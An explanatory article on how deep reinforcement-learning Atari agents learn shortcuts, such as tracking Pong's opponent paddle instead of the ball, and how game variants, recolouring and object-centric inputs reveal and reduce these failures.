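One method of making such maps helps to explain why. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small patch of the latest image and measured how much the network's output changed. They repeated this for patches all over the screen. The importance of the spot $(i, j)$ at time $t$ is

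$$S(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

where $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of images up to time $t$, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the last image blurred around that spot, and $\pi_u$ stands for the scores that the network gives to the possible actions before it converts them into probabilities. If blurring the ball changes these scores a lot, the ball appears bright on the map.

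The formula squares the change and adds it up over all the actions, so the result is a single number that gives the size of the effect but not which action gained or why. One agent might read the height from the ball and look at the opponent to decide where to aim. Another might read the height from the opponent and look at the ball only to judge when it will arrive. Blurring any of the three objects would disturb either agent, so both maps could show three bright objects.

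Greydanus and colleagues came close to the later finding using a different method. They studied an A3C agent that had trained for 40 million frames and won more than 95% of its games, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But their maps suggested that while the agent was getting into position for the shot, it responded to little besides its own paddle, "not even the ball". After the shot, the map highlighted only the ball. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this particular opponent, learning a precise series of actions that worked because the ball and the opponent moved predictably.

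They were right to suspect that the agent depended on the opponent's fixed behaviour, but they proposed a different mechanism. An agent that infers the ball's height from the opponent's paddle should respond strongly to that paddle as the ball approaches, and their agent did not. A memorised series of actions could not explain the later results either, because those agents had trained with sticky actions, which disrupt any fixed sequence. The two groups may have studied agents that had learned different strategies.

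The 2018 maps may also have understated the ball's importance. That agent's network had a memory that carried information from one image to the next, and the researchers blurred only the latest image. If the memory already held the ball's path from earlier images, blurring the ball in one image would have changed little. Greydanus and colleagues based their interpretation on videos of a few games and did not change the opponent to see whether the agent would fail.

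Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen addressed this gap in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020). They found that researchers often drew subjective, unfalsifiable conclusions from importance maps. They proposed turning each conclusion into a prediction about what the agent would do if the game changed, and then changing the game to check. They argued that the maps can suggest explanations but not establish them. The Pong case supports this view. The maps marked the opponent as important, which could have prompted someone to ask what the agent used it for, but answering that question required a test.

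Saliency maps can reveal a shortcut if the cue is somewhere a proper player has no reason to look. Greydanus and colleagues demonstrated this by adding pixels at the top of the screen that showed an expert's preferred move. An agent that attends to such pixels is clearly doing something wrong, and even people with no training in the field could see this in the maps. The opponent's paddle is harder to recognise as a shortcut because it belongs in the game and a good player might have reason to watch it.

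### Removing the opponent from the agent's inputs

Because a SCoBot works from a list of objects, a person can correct it by deleting entries from the list, which Delfosse and colleagues call pruning. Pruning can remove a whole object, a property such as colour, a relation between two objects or an unnecessary action. For Pong, the researchers removed the opponent and trained new SCoBots, so the tree could no longer use the distance between the paddles.

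The new agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots that could see the opponent. The team also removed colours, several relations and two redundant actions, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it still shows that an agent can win easily at Pong without information about the opponent. The researchers explain that the agent only has to return the ball at a steep angle, which makes it hard for the opponent to reach. Earlier SCoBots had therefore relied on the opponent even though they could have played equally well with the other information they received.

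The corrected agents could also play the version with the hidden opponent. This result is weaker than it may seem, because these agents never receive the opponent as input, so hiding it cannot affect them. It does confirm that the hidden-opponent variant is playable and that the earlier agents failed because of what they had learned. The correction also required people to know which object was causing the problem. If they had removed the ball by mistake, the agent could have relied only on the shortcut.

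A pixel-based agent has no list from which to delete the opponent, but its reward can be changed instead. A beginner rarely scores in Pong because it usually has to hit the ball with one of the three outermost pixels at either end of its paddle, and the opponent still reaches about 22% of such shots. The ball can be at any of about 156 heights, so Delfosse and colleagues estimate the chance of a successful shot at 6/156 × 0.78, or about 3%, which is roughly 33 attempts per point. In their experiment, a random player needed an average of 2,230 steps to score.

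They then gave a SCoBot an additional reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height. A beginner with this reward made a winning shot about every 820 steps. The researchers had added the reward to speed up learning, but observed that agents trained with it did not rely on the opponent either. The ordinary reward does not favour following the ball over following the opponent, while the additional one does so directly. Like pruning, this method requires someone to know beforehand what the agent should watch.

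### What IMPALA's result implies

In their 2025 paper, Delfosse and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts, whichever algorithm they use, but IMPALA is an exception in Pong. Its average score fell from 9 in the original game to 6 in the variant, and the confidence intervals overlap so much that its true performance may not have fallen at all. Even if its true score in the variant were 1, the bottom of the interval, it would have kept 73% of its advantage over random play. An agent that judged the ball's height mainly from the opponent's position would be very unlikely to keep that much.

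C51's result makes it less likely that IMPALA was protected because it hadn't trained well enough to discover the shortcut. IMPALA was weaker than most of the other agents in the original game, but C51 was weaker still, at 5 points, and it fell to −13. IMPALA's more complex network could also explain the difference, but the paper is inconsistent about which networks the other agents used. The main text states that they all used the same simpler network, while the appendix describes the PPO agents as having an IMPALA-style one. If the appendix is right, PPO fell by 33 points with a similar network, so the network alone can't be what protected IMPALA.

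The researchers suggest that IMPALA may owe its general robustness to its training method, which gathers experience in parallel, corrects for some of that experience coming from slightly outdated versions of the agent, and changes the agent's behaviour more smoothly. They did not test these explanations separately. They also had to evaluate the IMPALA agents on a different computer with different software. IMPALA's scores collapsed in several other games, so the variants evidently worked on that computer, but the different set-up could still have affected the Pong result.

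The shortcut seems common in Pong agents but not inevitable. It appeared in PPO agents from three separate experiments, in several relatives of DQN and in SCoBots, though the same research group ran all of these tests. IMPALA seems to have learned to follow the ball instead, even though it trained on the same game with the same points. To find out what made the difference, researchers would need to train agents that differ in only one respect, such as the network or the way they gather experience, and test all of them on Lazy Enemy with the same software.

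## Games with the dangers removed

In Pong, an agent gains points only by winning rallies, so the score measures the intended task. In some other Atari games, a player also earns points from the hazards, for example by fighting enemies that get in the way. Removing those hazards makes the game easier for a person, but it also removes points that an agent may have spent its whole training learning to collect. If the agent then scores 0, it may not be because it relied on a misleading cue, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong.

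HackAtari can remove or freeze the hazards in Kangaroo, Donkey Kong, Seaquest, Frostbite and Freeway. This also removes a source of points in Kangaroo and Seaquest, and probably in Donkey Kong. Scoring in Frostbite and Freeway doesn't change, so a drop in an agent's score is easier to interpret in those games.

### Kangaroo without monkeys

In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who has to climb ladders from the bottom floor to reach her joey at the top. Monkeys punch her and throw coconuts, and other coconuts fall from above. The player gets points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. The No Danger variant removes the monkeys and coconuts.

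Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tested six deep agents that had trained on the original game. The table also includes their results for Seaquest, which raises a similar problem.

| Player | Kangaroo | Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts | Seaquest | Seaquest without enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9,669 | 19 | 5,916 | 268 |
| C51 | 7,456 | 6 | 123,623 | 0 |
| PPO | 13,525 | 0 | 1,836 | 0 |
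| IMPALA | 6,244 | 0 | 951 | 0 |
| i-DQN | 14,269 | 15 | 6,336 | 1,134 |
| MDQN | 13,588 | 81 | 18,170 | 1,392 |
| People | 460 | 2,431 | 2,626 | 12,192 |
| Random play | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

In Kangaroo, every agent lost at least 99% of its advantage over random play, while people scored about five times as much as before. The smaller 2024 HackAtari study found the same pattern. The scores of its PPO agents, which had much less training, fell from 1,838 to 0, while human scores rose from 2,344 to 12,200.

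In the original game, PPO scored more than four times the human reference in 2025, which is 3,035 points by a professional game tester. But the agents had not earned their points by rescuing the joey. In their work on SCoBots, which are agents with readable decision trees, Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, because this earns more in total than climbing to the top. The HackAtari paper reports that it earns 4.5 times as much.

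Whether this is a failure depends on how one defines the task. The game's documentation describes a mother trying to reach the top floor, where monkeys hold her joey captive. Delfosse and colleagues (2025) summarise the object of the game as scoring as many points as possible while rescuing the joey. During training the agent receives only the points, so staying with the monkeys is a sensible solution to the problem the researchers set. Delfosse and colleagues call Kangaroo's scoring an ill-defined reward, meaning that maximising it produces behaviour that nobody intended. In Pong, by contrast, an agent that tracked the ball would have earned just as much as one that tracked the opponent.

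The scoring doesn't fully explain the zeros, though. A player who cared only about points and understood the whole game would punch monkeys while there were any and head for the joey when there were none. The agents did not do this. They could not learn during the test, so they would have needed to know the route to the joey already, and the scoring leaves open why they had never learned it.

### Rewards that agents never find

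Delfosse and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on No Danger, which removes the monkeys and so leaves nothing more rewarding to distract the agents from learning the route. After 10 million frames, the agents still scored 0.

An agent has to find a reward by chance before it can learn to repeat what led to it. In No Danger, an untrained agent pressing buttons at random would have to find the ladders and climb several floors to reach the joey. Random play scored 0 in this variant in both studies. Researchers call such a reward sparse and the search for it exploration. PPO explores mostly by varying its actions at random, which is a poor way to find a long route.

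A third version of the game supports this explanation. In Safe and Close, the monkeys and coconuts are also gone, but the kangaroo starts at random on the first, second or third floor. Agents trained on this version did learn to reach the joey. Since only the starting position differs from No Danger, the agents in No Danger evidently failed because the reward was too far away. The joey's reward is large enough to learn from once an agent has found it.

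The same difficulty may explain the behaviour of agents trained on the original game. The SCoBot paper attributes it to the higher total reward for punching monkeys. The HackAtari paper instead explains the zeros by saying that PPO agents never received a reward for reaching the end of the level. If that is right, the agents never learned that reaching the joey was worth anything, and making it more valuable would change nothing on its own. Researchers could settle this by recording how often an agent reaches the joey during training. If it gets there regularly and still goes back to the monkeys, the scoring is the cause, but if it never gets there, the main problem is exploration.

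Donkey Kong gave almost the same results. The player controls Mario, who must climb to the top of the screen to save Pauline from the ape Donkey Kong while jumping over rolling barrels. The variant removes the barrels. In the 2024 study, the PPO agents' score fell from 3,480 points in the original to 0 in the variant. Agents trained without barrels also scored 0 there, as did random play. People averaged 7,320 points in the original. In the variant, they all reached 50,000, where the researchers stopped the game because nothing could kill Mario. The human average for the variant is therefore a lower bound, and its standard deviation is 0 because of the cap.

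PPO presumably earned its original score by jumping over barrels, since it had not learned to finish the level. Finishing levels seems to earn more points, since people who did so in the variant without barrels scored at least 50,000 within a few minutes. If so, the scoring would favour the intended goal over the long run, and the agents failed to find the better strategy. HackAtari can also start Mario at a random point, so researchers could make the same comparison as in Kangaroo.

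### A reward for approaching the joey

The SCoBot researchers tried to correct the behaviour in Kangaroo with an additional reward, as they did in Pong. Because a SCoBot calculates relations between objects, a person can build a reward from them:

$$R^{\text{exp}} = \sum_{g} \alpha_g \, g$$

Here each $g$ is the value of one relation, such as the distance between two objects, and $\alpha_g$ is a weight that a person chooses. A positive weight rewards the agent for large values, and a negative weight penalises it for them. For Kangaroo, Delfosse and colleagues used the distance between the mother and the joey, so the agent earned more as it got closer.

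They also measured whether the agents completed the level, which the game's score does not show. SCoBots with the additional reward reached a completion score of 100%. Ordinary deep agents and SCoBots without the additional reward had fairly high game scores but did not complete levels. The HackAtari team later reported that it could reproduce the correction with its own tool.

The correction addresses both possible causes at once, so its success does not show which one mattered. It makes the joey more valuable relative to the monkeys, which addresses the scoring, and it gives the agent feedback throughout the climb, even before the agent first reaches the top, which addresses exploration. A large bonus given only on arrival would change the scoring but leave the reward as hard to find as before. Comparing agents trained with that bonus to agents trained with the distance reward would therefore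 separate the two effects. The corrected agents had also trained without some of the objects and relations that the researchers considered unimportant, though this alone seems unlikely to have sent them to the joey.

Researchers can discover the gap between score and goal in Kangaroo without altering the game. They can measure level completion in the original by counting rescued joeys, although Pong has nothing comparable to count.

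### Seaquest without enemies

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots sharks and enemy submarines, picks up divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Divers earn points only when the submarine surfaces with six of them on board. If it surfaces with fewer, the player loses one. With the enemies removed, the player can score only by surfacing with six divers.

In Seaquest without enemies, people's scores rose from 2,626 to 12,192 points. C51 scored 123,623 in the original game, almost three times the professional tester's 42,055, but fell to 0 in this variant, as did PPO and IMPALA. The 2024 study again found that PPO could not learn the variant from scratch in 10 million steps, and Delfosse and colleagues compare this to Kangaroo. An untrained agent must pick up six divers and surface before it receives any reward, and random play never managed this.

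Unlike in Kangaroo, the confidence intervals for MDQN's score of 1,392 and i-DQN's score of 1,134 both exclude 0. The two agents can only have earned these points by delivering divers, so they must have learned to do so in the original game, even though their main source of points there was shooting enemies. They still lost 92% and 82% of their advantage over random play, respectively. Some of this loss is the points they could no longer earn from enemies. Agents may also deliver divers less reliably in an empty sea, for instance because enemies normally influence where they steer. The total scores do not separate these effects, but splitting each agent's original score into points from enemies and points from divers would, because one could then compare the diver points in the two versions.

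There is some evidence that agents can learn to deliver divers under easier conditions. In another variant, the oxygen never runs out but the enemies remain. Agents trained on it learned to shoot more enemies and to surface once they had collected enough divers. The submarine survived longer, which probably gave them more chances to come across the reward.

A reward function that a language model wrote for Seaquest offers another way to make it easier for the agent to learn about divers. It gives the agent 0.1 for touching a diver and 0.05 for hitting an enemy, with deductions for collisions, enemy missiles and low oxygen. The agent therefore gets a reward for the first diver instead of having to wait for the sixth. But this function also falls short of the intended goal. It doesn't reward bringing divers to the surface, so an agent could do well by picking up divers and never delivering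 them.

### Frostbite on still ice

Frostbite avoids the problem of missing points. The player hops between rows of ice blocks that drift sideways on a river. Landing on white blocks turns them blue and adds a block to an igloo on the shore. The player loses a life by falling into the water, and birds, crabs and a polar bear are further dangers. In the still-ice variants, the blocks don't drift. The player gets points for the same hops as before, so an agent that has learned to hop safely should still earn them.

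In the 2025 experiments, the agents scored almost nothing after the change. MDQN fell from 8,349 points to 28, i-DQN from 6,198 to 0, DQN from 5,431 to 198 and C51 from 5,165 to 22. IMPALA, which was already weak in the original game, fell from 281 to 0. The 2024 study also froze the ice in place, but the performance of its PPO agents hardly dropped.

| Player | 2024, original | 2024, still ice | 2025, original | 2025, still ice |
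|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on the original | 313 | 265 | 301 | 9 |
| PPO, trained on still ice | not applicable | 991 | not applicable | not reported |
| People | 4,916 | 29,360 | 1,373 | 7,540 |
| Random play | not reported | 59 | 71 | 8 |

The PPO agents in the two studies were about equally good at the original game, so their skill does not explain the difference between 265 and 9, but the position of the ice blocks might. Delfosse and colleagues fixed the blocks in one position in 2024, then in 2025 used a layout that HackAtari labels easy, in which the blocks line up with each other. Random play also scored far lower in the 2025 layout, at 8 points against 59, which suggests that a player there is less likely to land on a block by accident.

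The agents may have learned to wait for ice to drift within reach and then jump. With drifting ice, a player can cross the river largely by timing the jumps. If the blocks don't move and are out of reach, waiting doesn't help, and the player has to walk sideways first. If the blocks are within reach, the habit still works. This would fit both results, but neither paper reports where the agents jumped or how they died.

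People's scores rose in both layouts, so still ice does not seem to make the game harder for them. The size of the rise is very uncertain. In 2025 the 95% confidence interval ran from 167 to 2,834 points in the original and from 1,369 to 15,306 in the variant, and in 2024 the standard deviation in the variant was 19,120. PPO agents trained on still ice in the 2024 layout scored 991, three times as much as agents in the original game, so still ice itself is probably not too hard for the algorithm.

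### Freeway with the traffic stopped

Freeway is even simpler. The player's chicken can only move up and down, a game lasts two minutes and 16 seconds, and each crossing earns one point. If the cars stand still and leave the chicken's path clear, the best strategy is to hold the joystick up for the whole game, so an agent that had learned only to go up would get a near-perfect score.

Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tested two variants that stopped all the cars, which produced very different scores. The variant in the human study, "stop all cars", halts the traffic and moves some cars to set positions. The paper's list of variants does not describe the other, "stop all cars edge", but the name suggests that the cars stand at the edge of the screen. Another variant stops one car at random while the others keep driving.

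| Player | Moving traffic | "Stop all cars edge" | "Stop all cars" | One random car stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 27 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| C51 | 32 | 34 | 0 | 22 |
| PPO | 31 | 39 | 8 | 21 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 11 | 35 | 22 |
| i-DQN | 33 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| MDQN | 34 | 40 | 0 | 24 |
| People | 18 | not tested | 36 | not tested |
| Random play | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The exact positions of the cars in "stop all cars" are not given, but the chicken's path must be clear. A car parked there would block the chicken for the whole game, yet people averaged 36 crossings and IMPALA 35. Cars may still be close to the path.

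MDQN crossed 40 times in the edge variant, or once every 3.4 seconds, and hardly ever in "stop all cars". PPO's crossings fell from 39 to 8 and C51's from 34 to 0. Both variants have the same goal, reward and best strategy, and no moving car threatens the chicken in either, so the drop for these three agents came from where the cars were parked.

The agents may have learned to stop whenever a car is close to the path. This works in moving traffic because the car soon passes and the chicken can go on. If the car is parked, the agent waits until the game ends. With the cars at the edge, none is close to the path, so the agent runs straight up. Such an agent would be reacting to where a car is and ignoring whether it is moving, although its four most recent images contain that information. Since every car in training was moving, the agent would never have needed to distinguish moving cars from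 parked ones.

The other agents do not fit this account. IMPALA did well in "stop all cars" but scored only 11 in the edge variant (confidence interval 6 to 19). DQN and i-DQN failed in both variants. These agents may have learned other habits or responded erratically to a road where nothing moves. Researchers could test this by parking a single car at different distances from the chicken's path and recording where the chicken stops. An agent with the waiting habit should stop just before the car's lane when the car is near the path.

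IMPALA's reversal also shows that judging an agent by a single variant is risky. Someone who tested only the edge variant would conclude that PPO, C51 and MDQN understand the game and IMPALA does not, but would conclude the opposite from testing only "stop all cars", the version in the study's main comparison with people.

Smaller changes to the traffic caused smaller losses. When one random car stopped, the agents lost between 29% and 52% of their scores. People did not play this version, and it may be harder than the original because the stopped car can block the chicken's path. The 2024 study offers a better comparison with its aligned traffic, in which all cars drive at the same speed, with five lanes in each direction. PPO agents trained on the original game fell from 31.4 crossings to 20.4, while people scored about the same on the original (21.7) and the variant (22.4). New PPO agents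 trained on aligned traffic reached 29.1. The variant is therefore little harder to learn or play than the original, yet agents trained on the original lost a third of their score.

### Telling the causes apart

A performance change of about −100% can mean different things in the five games, depending on whether the variant still rewards the behaviour the agent practised and whether a new agent can learn the variant at all.

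| Game | Does the practised behaviour still earn points? | Can a new agent learn the variant? | Most likely cause of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | No | Only when it can start nearer the joey | Badly specified reward, combined with weak exploration |
| Donkey Kong | Apparently not | PPO could not | Cannot be told apart; weak exploration is likely |
| Seaquest | Only delivering divers | PPO could not | Cannot be told apart |
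| Frostbite | Yes | Yes, in the 2024 layout | A habit that depends on drifting ice, not yet identified |
| Freeway | Yes | Yes | A shortcut, at least for PPO, C51 and MDQN |

Of the games in this section, Freeway provides the best evidence for a shortcut. The evidence from Pong is stronger because the researchers named the cue before they changed it. The waiting habit in Freeway is an explanation after the fact, and it covers only three of the six agents. Sparse reward cannot be the problem in Freeway, because the agents already knew how to earn points by crossing, and the C51 curriculum experiment confirms that a new agent can learn to cross when the cars stand still.

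Frostbite also rules out a missing reward as the cause, but the two layouts differ so much that it is unclear what the agents lacked. Testing the same agents on both layouts would show how much their performance depends on the position of the ice.

Delfosse and colleagues (2025) count the drops in Kangaroo and Seaquest, like those in Frostbite and Freeway, as evidence that deep agents have not learned policies aligned with the intended task. They are right about Kangaroo, where the agents do not go for the joey. But this finding reflects the scoring and the difficulty of finding the joey as much as how the agents read the screen. An agent that perceived every object correctly and predicted every movement could still have learned to stand on the bottom floor and punch monkeys.

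## Recoloured and shifted objects, and agents that are given objects

Recolouring an object does not change a game's rules, rewards or best moves. An agent that still recognises the object can play exactly as before, so a lower score cannot be explained by a missing source of points, unlike in Kangaroo. The 2025 experiments included several recoloured variants, and others in which objects were shifted slightly but looked the same.

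### Scores after a change of colour

| Game | Version | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | MDQN | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Original | 92 | 77 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 95 | 2 |
| | Red player | −2 | −7 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Breakout | Original | 123 | 41 | 391 | 303 | 259 | 284 | 1 |
| | All bricks red | 144 | 23 | 413 | 247 | 103 | 261 | 1 |
| | Red paddle and ball | 4 | 2 | 4 | 76 | 8 | 15 | 1 |
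| Freeway | Original | 27 | 32 | 31 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 0 |
| | Black cars | 10 | 18 | 25 | 28 | 26 | 25 | 0 |
| River Raid | Original | 14,030 | – | 16,186 | 17,421 | 11,251 | 15,340 | 1,534 |
| | New colours | 439 | – | 368 | 721 | 379 | 234 | 1,476 |

In Boxing, the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. All six agents won easily in the original game but scored slightly less than random play when their own fighter was coloured red.

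In Breakout, the effect of recolouring depends on which objects change. With all the bricks red, PPO did no worse, and only i-DQN clearly lost points. With a red paddle and ball, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4, and even IMPALA, which coped best, kept only a quarter of its advantage over random play. The change is small to the human eye; Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), who tested the same variant in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, describe the paddle as only a little redder than normal. The difference between the two variants fits the earlier finding that Breakout agents return the ball reliably but hardly aim it. Such an agent has to locate the ball and the paddle, but the colour of the bricks makes little difference to it.

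The losses in Freeway were smaller, from 15% for IMPALA to 63% for DQN. In River Raid, where the player flies a jet up a river and shoots at targets, the agents did far worse than random play in the same colours. An agent that had only lost its skill should score about as much as random play, so these agents were probably responding to the new colours with harmful moves.

How much new colours lower an agent's score depends on the colours. Blüml and colleagues tried three colour sets in River Raid. Their PPO agents scored 7,888 with the original colours, 414 and 494 with two of the new sets, and 5,542 with the third. DQN's score fell from 9,423 to 245, 260 and 6,350. All three sets were new to the agents, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the two large drops.

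### How a greyscale image can hide an object

The agents never receive the colour red as such. Before an image reaches the network, the program converts each pixel to a single brightness value, usually with a weighted sum of its red, green and blue parts:

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

Suppose a fighter changes from light grey, with RGB values of (214, 214, 214), to red, with values of (200, 50, 50). Its brightness falls from 214 to about 95. If the ring behind it has a brightness of 130, the fighter changes from lighter than its background to darker.

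This matters because of how a convolutional network, the standard kind for images, processes its input. Its first layer consists of small filters that slide across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the brightness values $x_{ij}$ in a small patch by learned weights $w_{ij}$, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero:

$$h = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,x_{ij}\Big)$$

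A filter for light shapes might have weights that add up to 1 in the centre of the patch and to −1 around it. When the light grey fighter fills the centre, the filter's output is 214 − 130 = 84. When the red fighter fills it, the total is 95 − 130 = −35, so the output is 0, the same as for an empty ring. Filters for dark shapes may respond instead. Because the opponent in Boxing is black, the network might then react to the red fighter as if it were a second opponent.

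A network could learn to respond to a fighter's shape at any brightness, but the brightness never varied during training, so nothing in training encouraged this. The same reasoning could explain the River Raid result if the third colour set keeps the light parts light and the dark parts dark. Comparing the brightness values in the three sets would show whether it does.

Shrinking the image makes small objects even harder to see. The Atari screen is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, so each pixel of the 84 by 84 image blends an area about two and a half screen pixels high and two wide. A ball that covers only a few screen pixels becomes one or two grey dots, and a darker colour makes them fainter still.

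### Checking that the agent can still see the object

If a recoloured object has the same brightness as the background, it disappears from the agent's input. A low score would then be no evidence of what the agent had learned. Human scores can't rule this out, because people play on the full-sized colour screen, where they can easily see a red fighter on a green background.

The simplest way to check that a recoloured object is still visible is to save the 84 by 84 images that the network receives and compare the object's brightness with that of the surrounding pixels, before and after the change. A more demanding check is to train a new agent on the recoloured game with the same image processing, as Delfosse and colleagues did in 2024 to confirm that other variants were playable. If the new agent learns to play well, the object is visible enough. Researchers could also add a control variant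 with a new colour of the same brightness as the old one. This change should not affect a greyscale agent, so if its score fell, the edit must have altered something else.

The Breakout scores indicate that agents could still see the ball after it was recoloured. With the red paddle and ball, IMPALA earned 76 points and the PPO agents of Blüml and colleagues averaged 36, whereas random play earned 1. An agent that could not see the ball would be unlikely to return it often enough to earn these scores. The Boxing scores do not show whether agents could see the red fighter. The best result for a pixel-based agent in either study was about 9 points, which could reflect either what the network had learned or a fighter that had become too faint.

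The two studies also differ in training length. Blüml's agents trained for 40 million frames and those in the 2025 experiments for 200 million, so readers can compare the effect of the red paddle and ball at two stages of training.

| Agent | Original, 40 million frames | Red, 40 million frames | Original, 200 million frames | Red, 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 69 | 8 | 123 | 4 |
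| C51 | 35 | 5 | 41 | 2 |
| MDQN | 96 | 24 | 284 | 15 |
| PPO | 148 | 36 | 391 | 4 |

After more training, all four algorithms scored higher in the original game and lower in the variant. This resembles the overfitting that Farebrother and colleagues saw in Freeway. The comparison in the table is not controlled, since the two groups of PPO agents may have had different networks. Scores also did not fall consistently with more training in Freeway with black cars or in the recoloured River Raid. In Breakout, at least, longer training seems to have made the agents more dependent on the exact look of the ball and paddle.

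### Objects in a slightly different place

In Space Invaders, the player's cannon fires at rows of aliens from behind shields. Two variants move the shields right by one or three pixels, which a person would probably not notice.

| Shields | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | MDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 4,173 | 1,406 | 11,514 | 3,225 | 6,183 |
| One pixel to the right | 1,314 | 1,533 | 10,415 | 3,853 | 2,863 |
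| Three pixels to the right | 475 | 1,158 | 8,252 | 1,037 | 820 |

DQN lost 70% of its advantage over random play after a shift of one pixel and 91% after a shift of three. Scores in this game vary a lot, and for the smaller shift the confidence intervals barely avoid overlapping (949 to 2,302 against 2,305 to 7,020). The larger shift clearly hurt DQN and the two agents related to it. PPO and IMPALA may not have lost anything, since their intervals overlap widely in all three versions.

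With the shields shifted by three pixels, the scores of Blüml's MDQN agents fell from 2,163 to 812, and those of MDQN agents with five times as much training fell from 6,183 to 820. DQN agents scored 606 after the shift with the shorter training and 475 with the longer. The points gained through further training therefore seem to depend on the exact position of the shields. The agents might have learned precise spots from which to fire past a shield's edge. Logging the cannon's position would show how they find these spots. If they go by the shields, the spots should move with the shields, and if they go by the position on the screen, the cannon should keep returning to the old spots.

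Larger changes in position had equally uneven effects. When the two boxers swapped positions, IMPALA still scored 94, but PPO fell from 99 to 57 and C51 from 77 to −16. In Fishing Derby, a contest between two anglers, a variant puts the fish on different sides. PPO's score fell from 41 to −98 and MDQN's from 42 to −94, while IMPALA's fell only from 34 to 27 and i-DQN's from 32 to 20. The 2025 study did not test people on either variant, so its scores don't show whether a person would have to relearn anything.

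### Replacing the picture with objects

If agents fail because they are tied to particular pixels, one remedy is to give them the objects directly. Blüml and colleagues call their method OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking). It keeps the convolutional network but simplifies the image before the network receives it. They compared four kinds of simplified image and a list of numbers:

- Object masks keep the pixels inside a box around each object and blank out everything else.
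- Binary masks show each object as a plain white box on black, without its colour or shape.
- Class masks fill each box with a shade that depends on the kind of object.
- Planes use a separate black-and-white image for each kind of object.
- A semantic vector is a list of the objects' properties, such as position and size, taken from the last two frames. It goes into a network without image filters.

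The team trained every agent with PPO for 40 million frames on up to 12 games, using either one of these kinds of input or ordinary pixels. The table gives scores before and after each change, with sticky actions switched on.

| Change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Semantic vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red player and blue opponent | 93 → 9 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 96 | 91 → 92 |
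| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 148 → 36 | 216 → 99 | 259 → 256 | 222 → 216 | 371 → 390 | 33 → 34 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31 → 23 | 33 → 23 | 33 → 33 | 32 → 32 | 33 → 33 | 31 → 30 |
| River Raid, second colour set | 7,888 → 414 | 7,948 → 7,638 | 7,958 → 7,850 | 7,803 → 7,867 | 7,990 → 8,042 | 3,285 → 3,304 |
| Amidar, player drawn as a paint roller | 566 → 163 | 554 → 315 | 525 → 535 | 479 → 492 | 527 → 510 | 218 → 206 |
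| Amidar, enemies drawn as pigs | 566 → 555 | 554 → 384 | 525 → 513 | 479 → 516 | 527 → 108 | 218 → 412 |
| Space Invaders, shields three pixels off | 745 → 677 | 688 → 469 | 826 → 589 | 554 → 288 | 1,557 → 1,555 | 377 → 380 |

Agents given binary masks, class masks, planes or vectors were almost unaffected by all four colour changes. Their input was practically the same before and after recolouring, because OCAtari can read object positions from the console's memory and the white box that marks an object stays white whatever colour the object has on screen. An agent that had to find the objects in the picture itself might lose them when their colours changed. OCAtari's own vision program, for example, looks for objects by colour.

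Object masks are a better test because they keep the objects' colours. Agents with these masks lost about half their score in Breakout and nearly a third in Freeway. The Freeway loss may be partly a side effect of the masking, because a black car almost disappears on a blanked-out background. In River Raid, the agents with masks kept 96% of their score. The masks included the recoloured objects but not the river or its banks, which suggests that the new colours of the river and banks made the pixel-based agents' scores collapse.

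Changing the enemies in Amidar to pigs hurt plane agents, which had withstood every change of colour. Each plane shows one kind of object, so if the program counts a pig as a new kind, the plane that used to show the enemies is empty. That would explain why these agents' score fell from 527 to 108, while the change did not harm agents given binary masks, which ignore an object's kind. In the 2025 experiments, the score of vector agents fell from 357 to 25 on the same variant.

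### When the game itself changes

The 2025 study tested object-centric agents, including SCoBots, whose decisions people can read, on the same 15 variants that people played. It took the masked agents from Blüml's work, so they had trained for only a fifth as long as the pixel-based PPO agents. The table omits a Bowling variant because the study's mask scores for that game seem to be in the wrong columns. They match Blüml's figures only when each score is moved over by one column. In Boxing, the masked agents' scores match those for Blüml's variant, in which the opponent is also blue.

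| Change | Pixels | Binary masks | Planes | Semantic vector | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, paint roller | 1,052 → 271 | 525 → 535 | 527 → 510 | 357 → 301 | 116 → 116 |
| Boxing, red player | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | 97 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 371 → 390 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| Star Gunner, no mountains | 29,288 → 15,781 | 962 → 1,000 | 88,787 → 87,287 | 10,166 → 13,950 | 11,550 → 11,250 |
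| Space Invaders, shields three pixels off | 1,406 → 1,158 | 826 → 589 | 1,557 → 1,555 | 278 → 239 | 335 → 266 |
| Asterix, player becomes Obelix | 8,588 → 5,594 | 171 → 2,062 | 91,753 → 30,343 | 733 → 4,583 | 883 → 4,000 |
| Pong, Lazy Enemy | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |
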